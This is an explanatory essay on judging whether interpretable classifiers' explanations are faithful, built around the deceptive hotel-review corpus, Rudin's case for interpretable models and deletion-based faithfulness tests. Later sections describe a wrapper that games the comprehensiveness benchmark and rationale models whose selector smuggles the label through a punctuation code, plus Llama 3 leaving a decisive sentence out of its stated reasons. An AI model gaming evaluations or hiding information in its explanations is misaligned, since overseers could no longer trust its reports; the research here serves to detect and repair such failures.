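# How to judge whether an interpretable classifier's explanations are meaningful in high-stakes tasks

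## What an interpretable classifier is and what its explanations are for

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. It might label an e-mail as spam or ordinary mail, an X-ray as normal or suspicious, or a statement as honest or deceptive. An interpretable classifier also provides reasons that a person can read, such as a list of weighted words, a short set of rules, a similar past case or a written justification. People most want these reasons where a wrong classification does serious harm, as in medicine and criminal justice.

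To build a classifier with machine learning, the builders collect past cases, each with an input (such as the text of a review or the figures in a medical record) and a label, which is the correct class as far as anyone could establish it. The correct label, together with the procedure that established it, is the ground truth. A training algorithm then searches for a sorting rule that reproduces the labels from the inputs. Since a rule could do well by memorising its training cases, the builders keep some labelled cases out of training and measure the share that the finished rule gets right. This share, called the held-out accuracy, measures agreement with the labels on cases much like the training cases, and it may not carry over to cases of another kind.

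### The hotel reviews

Several studies of how to explain a lie detector use the same collection of hotel reviews. Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) built the first half in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*. They took the 20 Chicago hotels with the most reviews on the travel site TripAdvisor and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, one dollar each to write a fake review. They told each worker to imagine working in the hotel's marketing department for a boss who wanted a favourable review that sounded like a real customer's. They collected 400 fakes, each from a different worker. For the genuine reviews, they started with 6,977 TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels and removed any that were not five-star, were not in English, were shorter than 150 characters or came from first-time authors, whose reviews are more likely to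 be fake. From the remaining 2,124, they drew 400 that matched the fakes in length.

*Negative Deceptive Opinion Spam* (Ott, Cardie and Hancock, 2013) added the other half, using a similar method for negative reviews. The genuine negative reviews came from six sites, including Expedia and Yelp, according to the catalogue entry for *Deceptive Opinion Spam Corpus v1.4* (2022). The full set has 800 genuine and 800 deceptive reviews.

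The collection has flaws that affect what a classifier learns from it, but the researchers know which reviews are fake because they commissioned them, which is rare. People find the task very hard. Three student volunteers each read 160 of the positive reviews and got 53%, 57% and 62% right, where guessing would give 50%. One of them marked fewer than 12% as deceptive. Ott and colleagues' best program got 89.8% right on reviews of hotels that were not in its training data. If a simple program can detect something that readers miss, its explanations might be worth showing to them.

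### The linear score

The program itself is about as simple as classifiers get. Every word in the vocabulary has a number, its feature weight. The program counts the words in a review, multiplies each count by the word's weight, and adds everything up:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x₁ is the number of times the first word occurs, w₁ is that word's weight, and so on through the vocabulary. The constant b is the same for every review. The classifier picks one class if the score is above zero and the other if it is below, so b determines how much evidence it takes to cross the threshold. Training sets the weights and b.

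Suppose that positive scores mean "deceptive", and that "Chicago" has a weight of 0.9, "my" 0.5 and "bathroom" −0.6, with a constant of −0.8. A review with one "Chicago", two uses of "my" and one "bathroom" scores 0.9 + 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.5, so it is classified as deceptive. Without "Chicago", it would score −0.4 and be classified as genuine. These numbers are invented, but their signs match the classifier of Ott and colleagues, in which "Chicago" and "my" counted towards deception and "bathroom" towards honesty. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, trained a linear classifier of this sort on 80% of the full collection. It classified 87% of the remaining 320 reviews correctly.

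### Kinds of interpretable model

An interpretable model is one whose builders intend people to read its decision rule. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it by its constraints: the builder restricts the model, in ways that suit the field of use, so that people can understand it more easily. Often the constraint is a price on size. In the version that Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives for rules and trees, the training algorithm minimises

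error rate on the training cases + λ × size of the model

where size might be the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, the algorithm keeps an extra rule only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) instead calls a model interpretable to a user if that user, given the same inputs in familiar terms, would reach the same outputs. On this definition, a model can be interpretable to one person and not to another, and it can be partly interpretable. The hotel-review classifier is a fair example of a partly interpretable model, because anyone can read a single weight, but there are thousands of them and nobody can do the whole sum in their head.

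Weights are easier to use when they are small whole numbers and there are few of them. Rudin and colleagues reproduce such a scoring system for sleep apnoea. It adds 4 points for an age of 60 or over, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and 2 more if it is at least 40, and subtracts 6 for being female. A total above 1 is a positive screen. A slim woman of 62 with hypertension scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so she may need a test. This sum is the explanation for her result, and she can check it herself. With normal blood pressure, she would have scored −2.

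Rule lists and decision trees use conditions instead of sums. Rudin gives a rule list that predicts whether someone leaving prison or jail will be arrested again within two years. It checks three rules in order, predicting an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise, it predicts no arrest. The explanation for a prediction is the first rule that applies, plus the fact that no earlier rule did. A decision tree branches at each condition, and the explanation is the path of answers that leads to the prediction.

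A generalised additive model sums the contributions of its inputs, as a linear model does, but each input contributes through a curve instead of a single multiplier. The reader gets one graph per input. If the modelled risk climbs slowly with age and then jumps, the graph shows the jump. Rudin and colleagues mention one in mortality data at around retirement age.

Classifiers can also work by resemblance. The nearest-neighbour method gives a new case the majority label among the most similar past cases, and those cases are the explanation. Prototype models store a small number of typical cases, or typical parts of them. One such model, which identifies birds, supports the answer "clay-colored sparrow" by pairing the head in the new photograph with a stored image of a typical sparrow's head, then doing the same for the wing bars.

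*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the two steps of a concept bottleneck model. The first step scores the raw input on concepts that people have named in advance, which for a hotel review might be "describes the layout of the room" and "mentions a spouse". The second computes the classification from those scores, in the original design by a weighted sum. These models require extra labelling, because each training case needs a label for every concept as well as for the outcome.

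For long texts, a model can also use one component to select a few passages and a second to classify the text from those passages alone. These passages are the rationale, the part of the input that serves as the reason for the verdict.

### Explanations made afterwards

In all these designs, the explanation is part of the calculation that produced the verdict. A post-hoc explanation instead comes from a separate method applied to a model that was trained with no thought for readability, often a large neural network. LIME, a well-known method of this kind, makes many altered copies of a review by deleting words, records the network's output for each copy, and fits a small linear model to the results. The user sees a handful of weighted words that look just like the weights of a linear classifier, but they come from a model that approximates the network's behaviour on text similar to that review.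 The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) treats reliance on approximations, rather than on the model's own computation, as the basic limitation of post-hoc methods. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models from the start.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, also prefer interpretable models where feasible, but they point out in *Position* that many modern systems, such as large language models, have no known interpretable design. Madsen and colleagues have since narrowed this gap with Steerling-8B, a language model that passes its predictions through a layer of named concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000, and an unnamed remainder. Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that took 2 to 16 times as much computation to train.

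Written reasons from an ordinary language model fit neither category well. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), language models judged courtroom testimony and wrote reasons for their verdicts, such as vagueness and hesitation. The same model produces both the verdict and the reasons, so no separate method generates the explanation, but nothing in the model's design ensures that the reasons reflect the computation behind the verdict.

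Even with an interpretable model, someone has to decide what to show people. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, separates what an analyst can inspect from what a recipient can understand, and notes that somebody still has to communicate the result. Lai and Tan had a fully readable linear model, but their participants saw only the ten most heavily weighted words highlighted in each review. The highlighting did not show whether a word counted for or against honesty, because that would have revealed the verdict.

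### Who needs the explanation

A fake hotel review may spoil a traveller's weekend. The stakes are higher when the kind of classifier used to detect such reviews helps a police officer decide whether a reported robbery took place, a court weigh testimony, a border guard assess a traveller's story or an insurer look for fraud. A verdict of "deceptive" is then an accusation. The accused can rarely prove they were sincere, and mistakes often go unnoticed because the truth never comes out. High accuracy offers less protection than it seems to. If 2% of 10,000 insurance claims are false, a classifier that is right 87% of the time on both false and honest claims catches 174 of the 200 false claims and accuses 1,274 honest claimants. Nearly nine in ten of the people it flags have told the truth.

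American law already places some limits on relying on such tools. Lai and Tan note that trial judges must act as gatekeepers for polygraph evidence. They also cite a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, should not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. A person therefore makes the final decision and is one of several people who may want reasons.

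A developer wants to find the model's faults. Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which reflects the type of equipment rather than the patient's condition. To catch this, a developer needs to look across many cases, including ones the model got right. A judge or claims officer is deciding a single case and needs to know what the score leaves out. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, though they are supposed to factor it in themselves. An auditor checking whether a system treats groups of people differently learns little from the reasons for a single decision and needs to see the whole rule, or at least its behaviour over a large sample.

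The person judged also has practical reasons to ask whether the facts are right and what would have changed the result. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries. Rudin calculates that if typing errors affect 1% of entries, more than half of all forms contain at least one error (about 73%, if the errors are independent). To explain what would have changed the result, a lender might tell an applicant that $1,000 less debt would have secured the loan. A lie detector's equivalent might be that the statement would have been classified as honest if it had mentioned the bathroom once more. The accused can't sensibly act on that explanation, but it gives them a good reason to object.

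In practice, explanations do not serve these groups equally. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. About 59% wanted explanations to understand patterns in data, the same share wanted to increase trust, and 53% wanted to debug a model. Only 9% mentioned compliance with regulations, and 44% had trouble explaining results to end users. The sample is small, but the common goal of increasing trust fits poorly with the position of Rudin and colleagues, who insist that a readable model only lets people decide whether to trust it, and that distrust may be the right decision.

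### Five questions in one

Someone who asks whether an explanation is meaningful may therefore be asking any of five questions. The first is whether the explanation accurately describes what the model did (faithfulness). The second is whether the features it lists have a real connection with the outcome outside the model (real-world validity). The third is whether people can understand it, which researchers measure partly by how sensible it seems (plausibility) and partly by how well a person who has it can predict the model's output (simulatability). The fourth is whether people make better decisions when they see it (decision value). The fifth is whether the person being judged can use it to contest the decision.

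A good answer to one question does not settle the others. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) trained linear classifiers on ten different splits of the hotel reviews, and the word "Chicago" counted towards deception in all ten. An explanation that highlights the word is faithful, since its weight is part of the calculation, but the word is a much less secure sign of lying. The classifiers averaged 0.88 on Chicago hotels on the F1 scale, which combines false alarms and misses into one score with a maximum of 1. A classifier with the Chicago weights scored only 0.70 on hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. When the researchers trained a new classifier on those cities, the local city names were among the strongest signs of a fake. The researchers think people who invent a stay tend to mention the names of the hotel and the city, a habit that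 the word "Chicago" captures only in Chicago. In a laboratory study, all eight participants reported confusion when they saw the highlighted words without further comment, and several made up their own explanations, which were often wrong.

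## Faithfulness: whether the explanation describes the model

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a developer trains a second program on reasons that people wrote for their own judgements, then attaches its output to the hotel-review classifier's verdicts. The output will read well because it imitates human reasons, but nothing ensures that it describes how the classifier reached its verdicts.

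Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in court. A judge who sees a risk score with convincing reasons will assume the score was based on them. An explanation that looked odd would at least make the judge suspicious.

Nobody can check faithfulness by reading the explanations, because anyone able to tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject comparing explanations with reasons that people have marked as correct, since a faithful explanation of a wrong verdict should describe the mistake. They argue that better decisions don't prove faithfulness either, using a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its verdict is right and random punctuation when its verdict is wrong. Users find highlighted content words more convincing,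 so they follow the right verdicts more often and their decisions improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) likewise treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate dimensions of quality, each needing its own evaluation.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

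Rudin makes the best-known argument that faithfulness should determine which models people build. She holds that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, and that explaining a black box (a model that is too complicated to read or that its owner keeps secret) is a poor substitute. Some of her premises are stronger than others.

Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, at least where the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or the number of prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, a three-rule list for predicting rearrest has error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses 130-odd inputs. Interpretable models can even be more accurate, because people who can read a model notice faults in the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a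 fixed dataset, while correcting and reprocessing the data brought significant gains.

Other accuracy comparisons have mixed results. The review *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes one study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models won by a limited margin, and another, on public policy problems, that found no direct trade-off. Some interpretable methods also need more computing time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen of them on 216 datasets, and those that optimise for a small model took significantly longer to train. Rudin concedes this point but argues that the extra computing time and analysts' hours matter little compared with the consequences of a flawed model. Whether an interpretable model is as accurate as an opaque one has to be checked for each task, as a later section does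 for lie detectors. Even a small gap can matter, since one percentage point of accuracy on 10,000 insurance claims is 100 wrong verdicts.

The next premise is that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be the original model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation is wrong in some cases, even if it agrees with the model in 90% of them, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Even full agreement would not show that the explanation uses the same features as the model. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in data on reoffending, so a rule that mentions race can reproduce the output of a model that never uses it. Rudin thinks that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depends on race.

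Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that these explanations are approximations but argue that they can still be useful. Scientists learn from idealised models that are false, and experts' accounts of their own judgements often fail to match the process behind them. They cite one experiment in which post-hoc explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change, and another in which radiologists made more accurate decisions with highlighted X-rays. The radiologists' gain is not evidence of faithfulness, since the punctuation system would produce a gain too. Success at predicting the model is better evidence, because an explanation unrelated to the model would give people little help in predicting it. Rudin's argument also has a gap, because it concerns descriptions of a whole model, and a statement about a single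 decision can be entirely accurate while leaving out the rest of the model.

Rudin's third complaint is that explanations can leave out too much detail. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that a network relied on, but not how the network used them. For the same picture, the map for the label "Siberian husky" can look almost the same as the map for "flute". The criticism is fair, but it also applies to interpretable models when only part of the model is shown. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) proposes keeping post-hoc explanations and testing their limits, much as scientists do with expert judgement they know to be fallible.

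Rudin also relies on two practical premises: a judge can't easily combine a black box's score with facts the model ignores, such as the seriousness of the crime, and a complicated procedure invites errors. A list of the model's inputs would be a simpler remedy for part of the first problem, because it would show the judge that seriousness is missing. Hatherley and colleagues recommend supplying this kind of information, along with the system's reliability and known weak spots. The judge still wouldn't know how far to adjust the score. Typing errors depend on the number of entries on the form, so a readable sum of 130 terms would be just as prone to them as a black box with the same number of entries. Rudin's stronger point is that anyone troubleshooting an explained black box has two models to check.

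Everything then depends on the premise that interpretable models supply their own faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it, and the next section describes neural models that fail the test. Even a decision tree can give an explanation that includes irrelevant features. For example, a tree might first check whether a review mentions Chicago. If it does, the tree checks for "my", labels the review deceptive if it finds the word, and otherwise decides based on "bathroom". If the review does not mention Chicago, the tree labels it deceptive with "my" and genuine without. A review that contains both words follows the path "mentions Chicago, uses 'my'". That path is accurate, but the tree labels every review with "my" deceptive, so Chicago made no difference. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) reports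 real trees in which up to 60% of the features on some paths are redundant in this way, and concludes that trees themselves need explaining. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) calls their supposed interpretability a misconception. That seems too strong for a short tree, which a reader can inspect as a whole, but the redundancy is a good reason not to present a path alone as the reason for a decision.

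Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs as well. Rudin and colleagues restate this rule so that the deployer must prove no such model exists, and they expect that black boxes would then rarely qualify. Such proof is difficult, because a failed search for an interpretable model does not show that none exists. Rudin admits that the rule could discourage useful work if applied too broadly. Her milder alternative would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which they can measure.

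### Testing an explanation by deleting words

Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so critics can nearly always find a case where it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call for degrees of faithfulness, assessed for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. The usual test is to alter the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. This would catch the false explanation about race, because changing the defendant's race but not their age or record would leave the output of a model that ignores race unchanged.

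With text, researchers delete words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets for testing rationales, define two measures. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its chosen class for the text x, and let r be the rationale:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means that removing the highlighted words lowered the model's confidence in its prediction, as it should if they mattered. A negative value means that removing them raised the model's confidence. For sufficiency, a low value is good because it means the model was about as confident with those words alone as with the full text, or more confident.

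Some methods score every word instead of choosing a few. To evaluate these methods, DeYoung and colleagues either take the highest-scoring words, as many as people mark on average for that dataset, or average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They use random scores as a baseline. On movie reviews, the averaged comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME's word scores and 0.058 for random scores. DeYoung and colleagues offer the measures as a starting point and say that how best to measure faithfulness remains open.

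A small example shows how a true explanation can fail. Take a linear classifier with invented weights and a review that contains four of its words once each: "my" (+0.9), "luxury" (+0.6), "location" (−0.7) and "bathroom" (−0.4). The constant is +0.1, so the score is

0.9 + 0.6 − 0.7 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5

and the verdict is "deceptive". An explainer who reports the two heaviest words, ignoring signs, names "my" and "location". Another picks the two words that pushed hardest towards the verdict, "my" and "luxury". The table applies both measures to the raw score, to keep the arithmetic visible.

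| Rationale | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "my", "location" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| "my", "luxury" | −1.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 | −1.1 |

Converting the scores to probabilities in the standard way changes the comprehensiveness values to about 0.05 and 0.35, in the same order. The first rationale does badly on both measures, although it correctly identifies the largest weights. "My" and "location" push the score in opposite directions, so deleting both changes little. Both measures test whether the words supported the verdict, which the first rationale was not meant to show.

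A reader who sees the two words highlighted will probably assume that both are evidence of lying. Lai and Tan's participants saw this kind of highlighting, with words chosen by weight and no plus or minus signs. In the example, "location" is evidence against lying, since deleting it would raise the score from 0.5 to 1.2. The highlighting also leaves out the combined effect of the other words. Without "luxury", which isn't highlighted, the review would score −0.1 and count as genuine, but the same two words would be highlighted. Showing the signs would fix the first problem, but to fix the second, the reader also needs the other words' contributions, or at least their sum.

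One way to test an explanation is to remove the inputs one at a time, largest contribution first, and average the total fall in the model's output after each step. Even when the explanation gives exact contributions, its score depends on the model. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) compares two linear models that both return 1.0 for the same input. The contributions are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. The true explanation scores 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies on fewer inputs. Among neural networks on one dataset, the highest attainable score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues rescale each score between the worst and best that any ordering of the words could achieve.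 They found eleven published studies that had compared models without doing so.

Comprehensiveness, the drop in a model's confidence when the highlighted words are removed, can also be inflated without improving the explanations. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) wrapped a model in a program that detects whether words have been removed from the text. The program normally passes complete movie reviews to the original model, which gives the same verdicts and explanations as before. When the highlighted words are missing, it sets the confidence to zero. This raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for one explanation method. With the wrapper, even randomly highlighted words scored 0.65, higher than any of the real methods scored without it. The manipulation works because text with words removed looks different from ordinary writing,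 and a model's behaviour on one doesn't constrain its behaviour on the other. A model without such a wrapper can also respond strangely to text with missing words, in which case the test measures that response rather than the faithfulness of the explanation.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, use reconstruction rather than deletion. They rebuild the model's predictions by adding up the effects an explanation gives for each feature, then measure how closely the result matches the model on unseen cases. They also deliberately damaged some explanations to see which existing measures would detect it. Two measures that favor short or concentrated explanations gave the damaged versions better scores than the originals. The reconstruction test needs an effect for each feature, so it could not be applied to unsigned highlighting.

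### Why the tests disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. To compute infidelity, a tester uses the numbers in an explanation to predict how much the score will move under various changes to the input, then averages the squared errors. In the four-word example, the full list of signed contributions has an infidelity of zero, because deleting any set of words moves the score by exactly the sum of their contributions. The same list did badly on comprehensiveness and sufficiency when it was cut to its two largest entries regardless of sign.

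Shanklin and colleagues break each criterion down into three choices: which comparisons to make, how to assess each comparison, and how to aggregate the assessments. A criterion might test the review without the rationale, for example, or the rationale alone. A good result might be a large fall in the score, a small one, or a fall of the predicted size. Criteria usually average the assessments but sometimes compute a correlation. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published criteria in these terms without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

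They conclude that the criteria disagree because the general idea of faithfulness is incomplete. An explanation has to be accurate about something specific, but a set of highlighted words can be read as making different claims, and more precise measurement cannot decide between them. Highlighting "my" and "location" might mean that the verdict depends on these words, which is false because removing them does not change it. It might mean that the words are enough to produce the verdict, which is only trivially true, since the constant is positive and even an empty review would be classified as deceptive. Or it might mean that they have the largest weights, which is true.

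How an explanation will be used might help determine which one to choose. Shanklin and colleagues name three kinds of grounds for the choice: what the explanation is supposed to explain, what the institution's rules require, and what purpose it serves for the people affected. They apply these grounds to the notices American lenders must send stating the principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the applicant with an approved reference customer and divides the difference in score among factors such as credit history. It uses Shapley values, which average each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could change.

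The grounds for choosing a reference customer all favour one who barely qualified. The notice explains why the bank refused instead of approving, one of the regulator's examples uses applicants at or just above the passing score, and applicants want to know where they fell short. The Wells Fargo illustration used a much stronger customer, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input.

Factors that act together are harder to rank. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the risk score, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either factor in the pair would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice. If the bank had the applicant's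 credit use wrong, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone can also mislead. When either of two faults is enough to trigger the same penalty, fixing one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. Shanklin and colleagues do not resolve this conflict between the two ways of ranking. A lie detector's designers would face it too if a transcription error in one phrase mattered only in combination with another.

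### Training a model to be faithful

It is also possible to decide first what the explanation should mean and then train a model for which it holds. Madsen and colleagues did this with Steerling-8B, the language model that works through named concepts. They define faithfulness relative to a stated set of changes, such as hiding a word or turning down a concept, and set two conditions. The first, agreement, is that the explanation predicts the effect of each change to within a tolerance ξ:

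|observed change in score − predicted change| ≤ ξ

The second condition, validity, is that training prepared the model for inputs or internal states altered in this way. Deleting words from an ordinary model's input fails this condition, and Hsia and colleagues exploited that weakness.

Steerling-8B was trained to generate text by filling in hidden words, so text with hidden words is normal input for it. Agreement on concepts comes from the design of the last step, which scores each candidate word by adding the concepts' contributions and an unnamed remainder. Removing a contribution therefore changes the score by exactly that amount, so ξ is zero. The loss in performance did not grow as Madsen and colleagues increased the computing power a thousandfold.

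A component's label can be misleading even when the sums are exact. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a component labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. The number attached to it correctly predicts the effect of turning the component down, but the label doesn't fully describe what the component represents. Similarly, a lie detector built this way could have a concept called "evasive" that partly tracked a regional way of speaking. The guarantee also covers only the later part of the calculation, after the network has produced its concept scores. How it gets those scores from the text is much harder to inspect, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

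### Faithful reasons from a secret rule

Companies that sell predictions have a commercial reason to hide their models, even simple ones. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) show in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* how to give faithful reasons for individual decisions without publishing the rules. Their models are sets of rules, so a lender using one would refuse a loan when the applicant meets every condition of at least one rule. They count an explanation as faithful if it contains all the conditions of such a rule and any other conditions it contains are also true of the applicant. If the secret rule is "income under 5,000", the applicant may be told "income under 5,000 and age 20 or under". The method picks the extra conditions so that the explanation covers as few other people as possible, which slows down anyone trying to reconstruct the model by sending in test applications.

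To measure faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues used the explanations as a classifier on three credit datasets. Anyone who matched an explanation counted as refused, and the false-positive rate was the share of applicants accepted by the real model who matched one. For their own method the rate was zero on all three datasets. For LIME it was 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33%, so on the first dataset nearly a fifth of the accepted applicants matched a reason LIME had given for refusing somebody. The zeros follow from the definition, since anyone who meets a rule's conditions plus a few more has met the rule, and adding conditions at random also gave a rate of zero.

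The definition allows an explanation to include conditions that the model does not use. A 19-year-old who receives "income under 5,000 and age 20 or under" might reasonably decide to apply again at 21, and the model would refuse again, because age plays no part in the rule. Critics find the same redundancy in decision trees, but here it is added on purpose. The applicant can still check that the lender has the right income on file and appeal if it does not, and Zhong and colleagues would attach a warning that other reasons may exist. An auditor is worse off, because many such explanations together could suggest that the lender penalises the young, and only the secret rule would show that it doesn't.

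## Models with built-in explanations that can fail to describe them

In neural networks described as interpretable by design, one part produces something readable, such as a selected passage, a set of named concepts or a similar past case, and another part uses it to classify the input. Training rewards both parts for correct classifications, but it does not usually require the readable item to mean what a reader would think it means.

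### Passages that carry a code

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) set the pattern for models that classify a text from a rationale, a selection of its words that must be "short and sufficient". One network, the selector, marks these words, and another, the predictor, uses them to classify the text. The selector is trained without labels showing which words belong in the rationale. The design guarantees that the predictor receives only the marked words, although the selector processes the whole text.

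Suppose the selector has learned to recognise fake hotel reviews by itself. It reads the whole review, then selects a comma if the review looks fake and a full stop if it looks genuine. The predictor receives only that punctuation mark and learns that a comma means "deceptive". If the selector is right 88% of the time, so is the whole model. The rationale is as short as possible, and it is sufficient because the predictor needs nothing else to classify the review. But almost every review contains both marks, so the comma doesn't explain why the selector judged this one to be fake.

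*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) described almost this code, with full stops for positive texts and commas for negative ones, and called the problem degeneration. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a trained model correctly classified a review as positive about a beer's appearance, but its rationale was a single full stop. They chose the example for its clarity, so it doesn't indicate how common such cases are. In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021), a selector could reveal only one pixel of each handwritten digit, and the predictor still classified 96% of the digits correctly. Jethani and colleagues also prove that a penalty on long rationales can make a code the best solution. If the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the ideal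 selector reveals at most one feature.

The words a model selects can also look like a good explanation when they only encode its verdict. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical selector that first reaches a verdict in some unknown way, then marks the three most positive or most negative words to match. If it judged a review negative, the reader would see three negative words and have no reason to suspect that the verdict was reached some other way.

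Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition. A rationale encodes the label if

P(label | the words, and the fact that the selector chose them) ≠ P(label | the words)

In the comma example, about half of the reviews that contain a comma are fake, because half of the collection is fake. Among the reviews for which the selector chose the comma, 88% are fake, and the difference comes entirely from the selector's choice.

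The definition also covers rationales that name relevant words but omit the words that made them relevant. Puli and colleagues wrote short reviews that used one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film. Each review ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives. The researchers asked the language model Llama 3 for the sentiment about the film and for all the words it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the final sentence, which determined which adjective applied.

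To detect rationales that encode the label in the choice of input parts, Jethani and colleagues test whether a separate classifier can recover the label from the rationale. They train this classifier on randomly chosen parts of the input, so it cannot learn any meaning from the choice. If the rationale were a single comma, for example, the classifier could do no better than guessing. Puli and colleagues found that when rationales have to be very short, this test can rank one that encodes the label above one that doesn't, so they add a penalty for the information carried by the choice.

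### Repairs to the selector

The 2019 paper that described degeneration proposed adding a third network that tries to classify the text from the words the selector leaves out. The selector is trained to make this network fail, which prevents it from signalling the label by selecting only a comma, because the rest of the review would still reveal the label. Zheng and colleagues found that the selector can still pass a code to the predictor. It selects all the relevant words, plus the first word of the text for one label or the first two for the other. The third network then fails as intended, but the predictor can ignore everything except the code, and the longer rationale makes this harder to notice.

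Liu and colleagues attack the predictor directly with a third network, which searches genuine reviews, for example, for passages that the predictor would call deceptive. If it finds one, even a comma, the attack succeeds, and the predictor is then trained to treat that passage as uninformative by giving each class a probability of one half. On beer reviews, the attack succeeded very often against ordinary models and about half the time against repaired ones, the rate expected from guessing. On a set of hotel reviews labelled for the quality of service, the ordinary model was 97.5% accurate, but its rationales scored only 33.5 out of 100 for overlap with the passages that people had marked. The repair raised the overlap to 47.1 and lowered accuracy by half a point. The overlap measures plausibility, so the failed attacks are better evidence that the code is gone.

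A code also works only if the predictor can detect which inputs are hidden. Many models replace hidden inputs with zeros, which are easy to recognise. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) replace them with random values drawn from the data. This is certain to prevent codes only if the random values are plausible given the visible ones, such as an income that is plausible for the stated age. Such values are difficult to draw, so they draw each value independently, and they report no leakage in experiments on tables of numbers, images and genetic data. Independently drawn words would probably stand out in a sentence, so the method may protect text less well.

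Another option is to remove the separate selector. In the main version of *MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026), the network cuts a long text into overlapping excerpts and scores each one separately for every class. The highest-scoring excerpt for a class usually sets the score for that class. Since an excerpt's score depends only on its own words, the choice of excerpt can't be used to pass along information about the rest of the text. But the explanation is coarse. An excerpt is typically 256 tokens long, or roughly 190 words, so for many hotel reviews the explanation would be the whole review. The explanation also doesn't show how the network scores an excerpt, which Cadigan and colleagues examine with a post-hoc method.

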